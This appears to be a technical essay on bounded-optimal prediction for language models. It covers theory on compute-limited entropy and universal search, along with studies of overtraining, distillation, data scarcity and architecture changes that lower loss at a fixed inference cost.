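In a simulated mail sorter, a program that runs several neural networks in sequence can outperform the best single network. The networks read the postcode on each letter until the next letter arrives, at a random time. Slower networks are more accurate but more likely to be interrupted. With 40 networks to choose from and six letters arriving a minute, the optimal sequence achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network, with no additional computing resources. In this simulation a network's accuracy depends only on its running time, so the improvement comes entirely from how the program arranges the networks rather than from better training.

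### Allowing a constant factor

Russell and Subramanian suspected that strict bounded optimality was too demanding for general results, and defined a weaker property that ignores constant factors. A program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there is some number k for which

V(l, kM, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′

where kM is the same machine made k times as fast. This is the average-case version. The worst-case version compares the programs' lowest values over all environments of a given complexity, and only has to hold above some level of complexity.

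The weaker property allows one program to serve many situations. In the three-rule example, a program can run the best choices for deadlines of 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds in turn. On a machine four times as fast, it has an answer of quality 0.2 after half a second and one of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. At any time, its answer is at least as good as the one the best program on the original machine has by then, whatever the distribution of deadlines.

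The idea needs adjustment for language models, because a model with fixed weights does not predict better on a faster machine. The natural counterpart is a family of models of different sizes. The family is optimal up to a constant if a model with k times the inference budget always predicts at least as well as the best program for the original budget. For compute-optimal transformers, the fits in the previous section imply that k is at least 3 to 10, since a fully trained transformer of the same kind could match them at a third to a tenth of the size. There is no known upper limit on k. It might also grow with the budget, in which case the family would not be optimal even up to a constant.

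### From acting to predicting

Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, apply these standards to machine learning by treating the learner and the predictor as two separate agents. The learner acts by choosing a predictor, and the predictor acts by making predictions. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the perfectly rational one. The best predictor in a limited class resembles a bounded-optimal agent, although the class limits what the predictor can express and does not directly limit its computation. In these terms, a training budget constrains the learner and an inference budget constrains the predictor.

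A measure that fits the inference problem almost exactly comes from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. They take a family V of permitted predictors and define the V-entropy of an outcome Y, given an observation X, as the lowest expected loss in the family:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[X](Y)]

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the true outcome Y after seeing X. If V contains every function, the V-entropy is the ordinary Shannon entropy, the lowest possible expected loss, which the Bayes-optimal predictor achieves. Restricting V to a smaller family can raise the V-entropy but never lower it. If V consists of all programs that run within the inference budget on a given machine, the V-entropy is the bounded-optimal loss.

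The predictive V-information in X about Y is the amount by which seeing X lowers the V-entropy of Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message. In Shannon's theory, the encrypted message carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted text does, because an observer with unlimited computation could decrypt it. For an observer who cannot break the code, the encrypted message carries almost no V-information, and decrypting it creates some. Processing a message can never increase its Shannon information about something else.

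### Counting the length of the program

Finzi and colleagues also limit computation, but they add a penalty for the program's length. Their time-bounded probabilistic model is a program that takes any string of n bits and computes a probability for it within T(n) steps on a universal Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer. It must also be able to draw samples from the same distribution within T(n) steps, and its probabilities must add up to 1. Among all such programs, P\* is the one that minimises

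|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is its expected total loss on the data X, typically a whole dataset. This loss is also the number of bits needed to encode X using the program's predictions. The loss of P\* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). The length of P\* is the epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures how much structure an observer with this much computation can usefully extract from the data.

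Random bits have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that gives every string the same probability predicts them as well as any other program. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if it has many regularities that are worth the space they take up in a program.

Because of the length penalty, P\* is not always the bounded-optimal predictor. In the earlier example with eight contexts, the perfect program contained a list of four contexts. Naming one of eight contexts takes 3 bits, so the list adds about 12 bits to the program. The list saves 1 bit per prediction compared with giving each outcome a probability of 1/2. The program without the list therefore has the shorter total for five predictions, but the perfect program has the shorter total for a thousand, since the penalty matters less per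 prediction as the dataset grows. The perfect program is the bounded-optimal predictor in both cases, because the definition of that predictor counts length only if the program might not fit into the machine's memory.

### A string that no fast program can predict

Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom generators create the same kind of gap between the bounded-optimal and Bayes-optimal losses as the prime factors in the earlier example. These generators turn a random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. By definition, a program that runs in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish the output from truly random bits with at most an advantage ε that shrinks faster than any power of 1/k.

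The seed determines the whole string, so the string's Shannon entropy is only k bits. But its time-bounded entropy for polynomial-time programs is more than n − 2 − nε bits. For example, if a generator stretches 256 bits to a million, the Bayes-optimal predictor has an average loss of 0.000256 bits per bit of output. If the generator is secure, a fast predictor has an average loss of almost 1 bit per bit, about the same as guessing.

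The proof turns any good predictor into a test for randomness. Since probabilities add up to 1, a program P can give at most a fraction 2^−t of all n-bit strings a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which is 2ᵗ times their probability under uniform guessing. A truly random string is therefore in this group with a probability of at most 2^−t. For a pseudorandom string, the probability is at most 2^−t + ε, since otherwise testing for membership would distinguish pseudorandom strings from truly random ones. Summing these bounds for t = 1 to n shows that P can save at most 1 + nε bits on average compared with uniform guessing.

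The length penalty is essential because it keeps P to about n bits at most, so the test built from P is small enough for the generator's guarantee to cover. Without a limit on length, a program could contain all 2ᵏ possible outputs in sorted order, look up the beginning of the string and read off the rest. A limit on the machine's memory would also rule out such a program for long seeds.

No one has proved that pseudorandom generators exist, although modern cryptography relies on them. The theorem also does not establish how much ordinary text behaves like this. Configuration files contain random-looking keys and hashes, but most writing does not. The theorem does show that a predictor's loss can be very far above the Bayes-optimal loss and still be close to the lowest that any program could achieve with the same budget. A large reducible loss is therefore not enough to show that a better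 program exists within that budget.

### Three places to draw the budget

The Chinchilla experiments limited only training, while bounded optimality and V-entropy limit only the finished predictor. Finzi and colleagues find a limit on the predictor alone unsuitable for their purposes, because the best predictor in the family might take infinite data or computation to train. They prefer a single limit on training and inference together.

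The formal definition of P\* limits only the program's running time, so it does not by itself produce this combined limit. A program that already contained a trained model's weights would not need to do any training, but it would be very long, and every bit would add to the penalty. The neural estimates therefore use a shorter program that contains instructions for repeating the training run. This program trains the model and then uses it to predict, so both steps count towards the limit.

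The more rigorous of their two methods trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model. The program has to specify which samples to use, and this takes few bits if the student's predictions are already close to the teacher's. The other method estimates the program's length as the area between the model's loss curve during training and its final loss. In both cases, a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens and then predicts R tokens has to satisfy

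6ND + 2NR ≤ T

Training and prediction use equal amounts of computation when R is three times D. The three ways of drawing the budget lead to different models, and the differences increase with the budget. For dense transformers:

| What the budget covers | Constraint | What happens to the best model as the budget grows |
|---|---|---|
| Training only | 6ND ≤ C | N and D both grow, at about the same rate |
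| Inference only | 2N ≤ F for each token | N grows in proportion to F, and D has no limit |
| Training and inference, with R fixed | 6ND + 2NR ≤ T | D approaches R, and N grows in proportion to T |

The last row follows from the length penalty. Once the model is so large that its size no longer affects the loss, let L(D) be its loss after D tokens. By the second method, the program's length plus the loss on the R tokens comes to

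J(D) = ∫₀ᴰ L(u) du + (R − D) L(D)

The derivative is J′(D) = (R − D) L′(D). The loss falls with more training, so L′ is negative, and J decreases until D reaches R and increases after that. Training on more than R tokens would still lower the loss, but it would add more to the program's length than it saved on the data. At D = R, training takes three quarters of the total computation.

Under a training budget or the combined budget, the best model's compute per prediction can grow without limit, so we can learn little about the bounded-optimal predictor from results about either optimum.

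Finzi and colleagues also search only neural networks trained in particular ways, because searching all programs directly is intractable. They expect the resulting errors to be small in most cases, but Rule 30, one of their test cases, looks like an exception. Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Their transformers made no progress at predicting the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps, and the team estimated the time-bounded entropy at its maximum.

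A short program could make a perfect prediction by carrying out the 48 steps, which takes 48 × 64 = 3,072 simple cell updates. Even the smallest transformer in the experiment, with roughly 3,000 non-embedding parameters, spends about 6,000 FLOPs on each of the 64 cells, or nearly 400,000 in all. The bounded-optimal loss is therefore zero at every inference budget tested. A shortage of FLOPs did not limit the transformers, though their fixed number of layers or the way they learned may have. Any estimate of time-bounded entropy based on trained transformers can be too high for the same reason.

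### What the definition leaves open

"The best predictor for this inference budget" is undefined until we specify the machine and which resources the budget counts. The three-rule agent shows that the best program can change with the machine's speed. Different hardware is also fast at different operations. A graphics processor multiplies large matrices quickly, which suits transformers, but it may run a program full of branches and table lookups slowly even if that program needs fewer operations.

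A budget could also limit quantities other than FLOPs and memory. A limit on latency, the time until the answer arrives, favours computations with many steps that can run in parallel. A limit on depth, the number of steps that must run in sequence, affects tasks such as Rule 30, in which each row depends on the one before.

Finzi and colleagues note that their framework can accommodate other limits, including a restriction to models that a given training procedure can reach. This restriction would remove much of the problem by definition, because a model could count as optimal even if its parameters had a better setting that training cannot reach.

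It also matters whether the limit applies to each prediction or to the average. A dense transformer uses about the same computation to predict an obvious comma as to predict the answer to a hard arithmetic problem. A program with the same average budget could use fewer FLOPs on the comma and more on the answer. A strict per-token limit would rule this out, but the time limit in epiplexity allows it because it covers the whole string.

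Intermediate reasoning also makes it matter whether the budget is per token or per answer. A model that writes 100 tokens of working before a one-token answer uses about 101 times the computation of a model of the same size that answers at once. Both stay within a per-token budget, but with a per-answer budget, the model that answers at once could be about 101 times as large for the same computation.

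The best method can also change once the budget is large enough to compute intermediate steps. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on Rule 54, another cellular automaton, and compared models that predict the final row directly with models that write out the rows in between. With small budgets the direct models did better, apparently by learning many approximate regularities. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out the steps did better, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these models had learned the simple rule. The best program for a larger budget was therefore shorter and worked differently.

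The definition of bounded optimality also includes the environment, which here is the mixture of text to be predicted. A predictor that is bounded-optimal for one mixture may be far from optimal for another, and a limited budget makes this more likely because computation used for one kind of text is not available for another.

### Why no one can find the optimum or certify it

The inference problem does not count the computation used in the search, so in principle it could be solved by running every program that fits the machine on a large sample of text and keeping the best. The main difficulty is the number of programs, which for the 8-megabyte computer is 2^(2²⁶), a number with about 20 million digits. The amount of text needed is less of a problem. Xu and colleagues prove that a limited sample can estimate V-information accurately if the family of predictors is not too complex. For a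 finite family, the sample needed grows with the logarithm of the number of programs, and this logarithm is proportional to the programs' length in bits.

In practice researchers search the family with gradient descent, as Xu and colleagues suggest for V-entropy. This replaces the lowest loss in the family with the lowest loss that training found, so there is again a training gap. Russell and Subramanian prove that learning can come close to the bounded optimum for their sequences of rules. The shortfall in value is at most ε + 2ε_q, where ε is the largest error in the learned rules and ε_q is the largest error in the estimates of their quality. But the proof assumes a learning algorithm that reliably gets within ε of the best rule for each running time, and gradient descent on a large transformer has no such guarantee.

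Universal search is a theoretical way around the problem. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) traces it to an algorithm that Leonid Levin published in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, the prime factors of a large number can be checked by multiplying them. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, giving a program of l bits a share 2^−l of the total time, and stops when a program produces an answer that passes the check. If the fastest program is l bits long and takes t steps, including the check, the search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps.

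The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the size of the problem, so Levin search is asymptotically as fast as the best method, even if no one has discovered that method. But for a 100-byte program, the factor is about 10²⁴¹.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the multiplying factor to 5. His algorithm spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for ones that show that some program solves the problem within some time bound. Another 10% goes on computing these bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80% on running whichever program currently has the lowest bound. The total time is at most

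5 t_p(x) + d_p × (time to compute t_p(x)) + c_p

for every program p that provably solves the problem within t_p(x) steps. The enormous cost is now in the constants. The term c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and d_p with the combined length of the program and its time bound. Hutter himself calls his bounds on them "tremendous".

The restriction to provable programs also avoids the difficulty raised by Blum's speed-up theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. A best program always exists on a finite machine, but the theorem gives reason to doubt that the best program will stop changing as machines grow.

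Neither algorithm applies directly to predicting text. Hutter notes that his theorem does not help with poorly specified problems, and no one has a formal specification of the distribution of human writing. Levin's algorithm requires a quick way to check answers, but observing a single token cannot confirm that a predicted probability was right.

Universal search for agents also takes exponential computation, which the agent must repeat at every step. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* describes a universal time-bounded system that runs all programs up to length l and time limit t and picks the best output, which takes about 2ˡ × t time per step. It requires candidate programs to come with proofs. An agent that matched every such program within the same limit t would be much more useful, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that it may not exist. Russell and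 Subramanian said that they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded optimal program "unless k were enormous", and for the time-bounded system k is about 2ˡ.

Even someone who had the bounded-optimal predictor would usually be unable to prove that it was optimal. A proof would have to show that every other program within the budget has at least as high a loss. The entropy of the data is a general lower bound on the loss, but it proves optimality only for a predictor that reaches it, like the list of four contexts or the simulation of Rule 30. Higher lower bounds, like the one for pseudorandom strings, rest on unproved assumptions about what fast programs cannot do, and no one has derived such a bound for ordinary text.

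It is much easier to prove that a predictor is not optimal than to prove that it is. Finding one better program with the same inference budget is enough, and the difference between the two losses is a lower bound on how far the predictor's loss is from the lowest loss possible within that budget.

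## Experiments that improve a model without making it larger

Developers look for ways to improve a model without making it more expensive to run. Each success proves that the earlier model was not bounded-optimal, and the drop in loss on the same text is a lower bound on how far the earlier model's loss was above the optimum. Failed attempts show much less, because there may be a better program that no one has tried.

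Many efficiency studies fix training compute instead of inference compute, and a method that saves training compute does not necessarily produce a better model of a given size.

### Counting the cost of use

The simplest way to improve a compute-optimal model is to keep training it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out when this pays. They suppose that a developer wants a model with a particular loss ℓ and can estimate R, the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime. The developer then chooses N and D to minimise

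6ND + 2NR, subject to L(N, D) = ℓ

If R is zero, only training compute matters, and the Chinchilla allocation is optimal. As R grows, the second term increases the compute that large models need, so the best choice is a smaller model trained on more tokens. In the limit, N approaches the size at which reaching the target loss would require unlimited data, about a tenth of the compute-optimal size under Hoffmann's formula.

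There is no closed formula for the best N and D when R is above zero, and Sardana and colleagues find them numerically. But any solution has to satisfy a simple condition. A 1% larger model raises the whole lifetime cost by 1%, while 1% more training tokens raise only the training part. Balancing the two against their effects on the loss gives:

training gap / capacity gap = (α/β) × 6ND/(6ND + 2NR)

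The last fraction is the share of lifetime compute used for training. With the exponents from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the training gap's share of the reducible loss falls from 49% to 32% if training takes half of the lifetime compute, and to 9% if it takes a tenth.

For example, suppose a developer wants a model as good as a compute-optimal one with 30 billion parameters and expects it to process 10 trillion tokens. Sardana and colleagues calculate that the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28% of the total FLOPs. The savings can be larger in money than in FLOPs, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data when they generate text one token at a time. With an expected demand of 2 trillion tokens, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model uses only 1.3% more FLOPs over its lifetime than the most compute-efficient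 model of equal quality, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

### Longer training at a fixed size

Testing a model for bounded optimality means fixing its size and adding training tokens, whereas the lifetime objective compares models of different sizes that have the same loss. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any data. Longer runs lowered the loss and raised average scores on a large set of tasks, although each further reduction in loss took exponentially more tokens. Only the 150-million-parameter model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, and the larger ones stopped at 1,000 or earlier.

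Training on more data improved the models less than a formula fitted to ordinary runs would suggest. Sardana and colleagues got β = 0.13 and B = 26 when they fitted Hoffmann's formula only to their runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, and β = 0.24 and B = 139 when they used all their runs. For a model with a billion parameters, the first fit predicts that increasing the training data from 20 to 1,000 tokens per parameter will lower the loss by about 0.47 nats, while the second predicts only about 0.29.

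Hoffmann's team also had few runs above 100 tokens per parameter, so their formula may have the same bias. However, with coefficients fitted to all of Sardana's runs, the estimated training gap is still 43% of a compute-optimal model's reducible loss, not far from the earlier estimates. None of the fits described the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, which is another reason to be careful when extrapolating to unlimited data.

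### How far developers now go

Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models of different sizes, all trained on about 36 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training the smaller of its two models on 32 trillion tokens and the larger on 33 trillion.

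Many recent models use a mixture of experts, meaning they contain many blocks of weights, called experts, but run only a few of them for each token. Their compute per prediction therefore depends on the parameters used for that token, called active parameters, and the table includes only these.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
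| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (2025) | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 32 billion | 36 trillion | 1,100 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (2025) | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 670 |

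Models like these are common. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) compiled the number of training tokens per parameter for 257 base models (models before any fine-tuning). Among dense models, the median was about 6,800 for those with fewer than 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those with 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those with 10 to 100 billion. Among mixture-of-experts models, the median was 1,640 per active parameter. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with published weights has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

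The Chinchilla ratio comes from dense models, so it does not apply directly to mixture-of-experts models. By Epoch AI's count, Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, trained on 484 tokens per active parameter but 15.5 per total parameter.

Besiroglu's refit gives a rough estimate of how much overtraining improves a dense model with 8 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the capacity gap is 0.173 nats and the training gap is 0.166 nats. With 15 trillion tokens, the training gap falls to 0.032 nats, and the total reducible loss falls by 40%. The compute-optimal version would therefore be at least 0.13 nats above the bounded optimum for its inference budget. The real figure may well be smaller, because the calculation extrapolates far beyond the training runs used for the refit.

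By the same calculation, the training gap is only about 15% of the overtrained model's reducible loss. The large training gap of compute-optimal models is therefore weak evidence about the models people now use. If those models are far from the bounded optimum, the distance must be mostly in the formula's capacity gap, or in loss that the formula doesn't include.

### When longer training hurts

A lower loss does not guarantee a better model after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its training. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning on examples of helpful conversation, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did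 up to 3% worse at following instructions than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It performed only as well as a version with half as much training.

All these versions came from one run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. With enough noise, this sensitivity eventually outweighed the benefit of more training. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Gentler fine-tuning reduced the damage but also left the model less able to learn the new task.

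The effect did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, and the effect appeared in OLMo-1B at around 2,500. Many small models now exceed that ratio, and their developers fine-tune them anyway. We can't tell from their releases whether shorter training would have produced better assistants.

The longer run still gives a better predictor of the training text for the same inference compute, but the shorter run can produce a better assistant.

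### Learning from another model

Distillation trains a student model on the full set of probabilities that a teacher model assigns to the next token, rather than only on the token that came next. If "chocolate" and "tea" are equally likely to come next, as in the earlier example, ordinary training text shows the student one of these words at a time, so it needs many examples to learn the probabilities. A good teacher provides both probabilities at once. The student stays the same size, so inference takes the same amount of compute.

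Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they used six teachers, each with about 20 tokens per parameter, and trained students of many sizes at fixed compute budgets. In another they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers. They found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's own loss. Their formula predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

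student's loss = teacher's loss + a term for how imperfectly the student imitates the teacher

The imitation term shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more tokens, but it grows when the teacher is much more capable than the student, so a better teacher can produce a worse student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports a similar pattern with newer architectures and up to 300 billion tokens. In its experiments, a teacher with 3.8 billion parameters led to better results on downstream tasks than one with 8 billion, and even teachers weaker than the student could help.

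Whether distillation beats ordinary training depends on what else the compute could buy. Counting the teacher, the cost is roughly

6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The terms are for training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher. Suppose that a student with a billion parameters learns from a teacher with 7 billion on 100 billion tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and running the teacher takes another 14 × 10²⁰. The same total would pay for ordinary training of the student on 333 billion tokens. If the developer must first train the teacher on 140 billion tokens, the total would pay for 1.3 trillion.

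Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a developer trains the teacher just to produce one student, ordinary training always gives that student a lower loss for the same total compute.

Below the threshold, distillation finds better parameters for the same program, so it closes part of the training gap. Busbridge and colleagues find that, with enough data, ordinary training and distillation approach the same loss for a student of a given size. This is some evidence that longer ordinary training leads towards the best parameters that gradient descent can find. It is weaker evidence about the best parameters that exist, because both methods rely on gradient descent and could miss the same solutions.

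### When the data run out

Training on more tokens is an option only if more tokens are available. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the compute used for pre-training quadruples. They therefore fixed the data at 200 million tokens and set no limit on training compute.

The usual responses are to repeat the data or to enlarge the model. Both eventually raised the loss, because the models began to memorise their training text. Much stronger weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero, prevented this. For the largest models, the best value was about 30 times the standard one. When weight decay, learning rate and the number of repetitions were all tuned, larger models always did better, and the trend suggested a loss of 3.43 nats for a model of unlimited size.

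Kim and colleagues did better still with an ensemble. They trained eight 300-million-parameter models from different random starting points and averaged their outputs, which takes eight times the inference compute of one model. To bring inference compute back to that of one model, they trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of the original data and text generated by the ensemble.

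| Model | Loss in nats | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 | 1 × |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 3.32 | 8 × |
| New model trained with text from the ensemble | 3.36 | 1 × |
| New model trained with text from one 300-million-parameter model | about 3.43 | 1 × |

The distilled model keeps 83% of the ensemble's advantage. It has the same size and architecture as the best single model and learned from the same 200 million tokens of human text, but its loss is 0.21 nats lower, which means the probability it gives the correct next token is 23% higher in geometric average. Its loss is also below the estimated limit for a single model of unlimited size trained directly on the data.

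The last row is more surprising because the teacher is no larger or better informed than its student. Kim and colleagues point to a theory that a model tends to learn only some of the useful patterns in its data, and that its random starting point determines which ones. A new model trained on both the data and its predecessor's text can combine two sets of patterns, much as an ensemble does.

These findings do not contradict the advice to avoid training a teacher for one student. Busbridge's comparison assumes the developer can use the teacher's compute on fresh text instead, but these experiments have no fresh text left. The size of the improvement also depends on this shortage. A 300-million-parameter model with 200 million tokens has less than one distinct token per parameter, so its training gap is much larger than that of commercial models. Kim and colleagues found similar data savings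 when they repeated the comparison between ordinary training, strong weight decay and ensembles with up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still far fewer than the trillions used in current training runs.

### Better designs at the same inference cost

Longer training and distillation can improve a model without changing its architecture. Changing the architecture can also lower the loss that a model using a given amount of inference compute approaches with unlimited data. The fitted formulas treat this limit as fixed by the model's size.

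Huang and colleagues tested one such change, latent feedback. An ordinary transformer computes an internal representation of each token, uses it to predict the next one, and starts again from the bottom layer. Their version also adds the top layer's result for each token to the input for the next token. That result is already available when the model generates text, so each generated token takes almost the same compute as before. Prompts take more compute because the model processes them several times, and training takes 20 to 27% more FLOPs per token.

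The team compared the two designs at equal size and training compute, using models of 60 to 778 million parameters. The ordinary transformer did better when data were scarce, but latent feedback overtook it above about 75 distinct tokens per parameter. At 400 tokens per parameter and a budget of two passes through the data, the ordinary transformer needed almost twice the training compute to match latent feedback's loss.

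With 778 million parameters and 100 distinct tokens per parameter, latent feedback had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer, 2.0413 nats compared with 2.0448. The savings in compute are large partly because a heavily trained model needs a lot more training to reduce its loss even slightly. According to the team's fitted formula, latent feedback behaves like a transformer with up to about 1.2 times the parameters. With unlimited data, this would lower the loss of the 778-million-parameter model by about 0.03 nats.

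Latent feedback is the better choice for a fixed inference budget, but not for a fixed training budget. Huang and colleagues calculate that using its extra training FLOPs for a larger ordinary transformer instead would lower the loss by a further 0.006 to 0.012 nats, but this transformer would need 20 to 27% more compute for every token it generated.

A mixture of experts offers a bigger saving in FLOPs. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that, with the same training data, its mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as its dense models with only a fifth of the active parameters. A dense transformer is therefore far from the best program if the inference budget counts only FLOPs. If the budget also limits memory, the comparison is less favourable to the mixture, because all the experts have to be stored. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 3 billion parameters for each token but has to store all 30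 billion.

The comparison would change again if the budget were measured in seconds. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, found that models with the same number of parameters can differ by a factor of 3.5 in response time. A chip has to compute the layers one after another but can do much of the work within a layer in parallel, so a wide model with few layers is faster than a narrow, deep one of the same size. In their tests, MiniCPM-1B was slower than the much larger Qwen2.5-14B.

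Bian and colleagues trained 63 models and added the ratio of width to depth to Hoffmann's formula, so that it could predict how much accuracy a faster shape would lose. They used it to design Morph-1B, which responds 1.8 times as fast as comparable open models with similar accuracy on standard tasks. The older open models are therefore not the best programs for a budget measured in seconds, even if they use FLOPs reasonably well.

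Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with, which makes it easy to overstate the gains from new designs. A badly tuned baseline is not bounded-optimal either, but beating it shows little about well-tuned models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) warns that many reported savings of 30% or more shrink against a well-tuned baseline, and cites tests in which newer optimisers saved at most 9% at 1.2 billion parameters. The paper's modified Llama architecture adds small layers that mix information between neighbouring tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the modified model matched the original's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer training tokens, and the original's learning rate was tuned separately.

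### Gains measured at the same training cost

The largest improvements come from studies that fix the training compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's and include the architecture, optimiser and training settings. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered by a classifier. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

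At the largest budget, six years of better data were worth a 12.0-fold increase in training compute, and six years of better recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they would be worth about a 44-fold increase.

Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model size grows with roughly the square root of training compute, so a more efficient training recipe reduces inference compute by a smaller factor than training compute. If this rule held for every recipe and dataset, a new model that matched an old one with 44 times less training compute would be about 6.7 times smaller. Better data alone would make it 3.5 times smaller. These conversions are rough because the best allocation varies with the recipe, but they suggest that the older models were far from the best use of their inference budgets.

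Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because losses on different datasets are not comparable. Part of the gain from data may come from choosing text that resembles the tests. A model that learned from such text could score higher without predicting the older dataset any better. Patel and Han also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from messier data. They note that many design improvements were valuable mainly because they made larger training runs possible.

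Comparing two generations of one model family at the same size avoids the conversion. Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B are both dense, have similar architectures and need about the same compute per token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores of 65.5 for Qwen3 and 55.1 for Qwen2.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but 83.6 and 83.3 on MMLU itself. Qwen3 was trained on twice as many tokens, including more science, code and synthetic text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of better data. It does show that a 32-billion-parameter transformer could do considerably better on some tasks than Qwen2.5-32B did, with almost no change in the compute needed to run it.

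## Experiments on tasks whose optimal predictor is known

Researchers can only estimate the Bayes-optimal loss for natural text, but they can also train models on sequences from a source they designed. Because they know the source's probabilities, they can often calculate the Bayes-optimal loss and subtract it from the model's loss.

For many of these sources, a short program can compute the optimal predictions with very little arithmetic. The bounded-optimal predictor is the best program for the model's inference budget. In these cases it has the same loss as the Bayes-optimal predictor, so the experiment measures how far the model's loss is from both.

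### Learning to identify the source

Suppose each training sequence comes from one of two coins, picked at random. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Before the first toss, the best prediction for heads is 0.5. After one head, there is a 90% chance that the coin is the one that favours heads, so the best prediction for the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A network that minimises its average loss over many such sequences has to make the same predictions, even though its weights stay fixed while it reads. This adaptation to each sequence is called in-context learning.

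In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried this with much richer families of sources. They trained transformers, LSTMs (older networks that read one symbol at a time and update a memory) and three other recurrent designs, each in three sizes.

In one family of tasks, the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of the most recent bits. For example, the next bit might depend only on the last bit if that was 0, but on the last two if it was 1. This source has three contexts (0, 01 and 11), each with its own probability that a 1 comes next. The optimal predictor is Context Tree Weighting (CTW), which averages the predictions of all such sources up to a maximum depth, here 24 bits, weighted by how well each one fits the sequence so far.

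The team measured regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that is given the source. Even CTW has some regret, because it must infer the source from the sequence. On sequences of 256 bits, larger networks of every design had less regret than smaller ones. The largest transformer, with six layers, matched CTW, and the largest LSTM came very close.

The match held only for sequences of the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs performed best. CTW works at any length, so the transformers had not learned a general version of its method.

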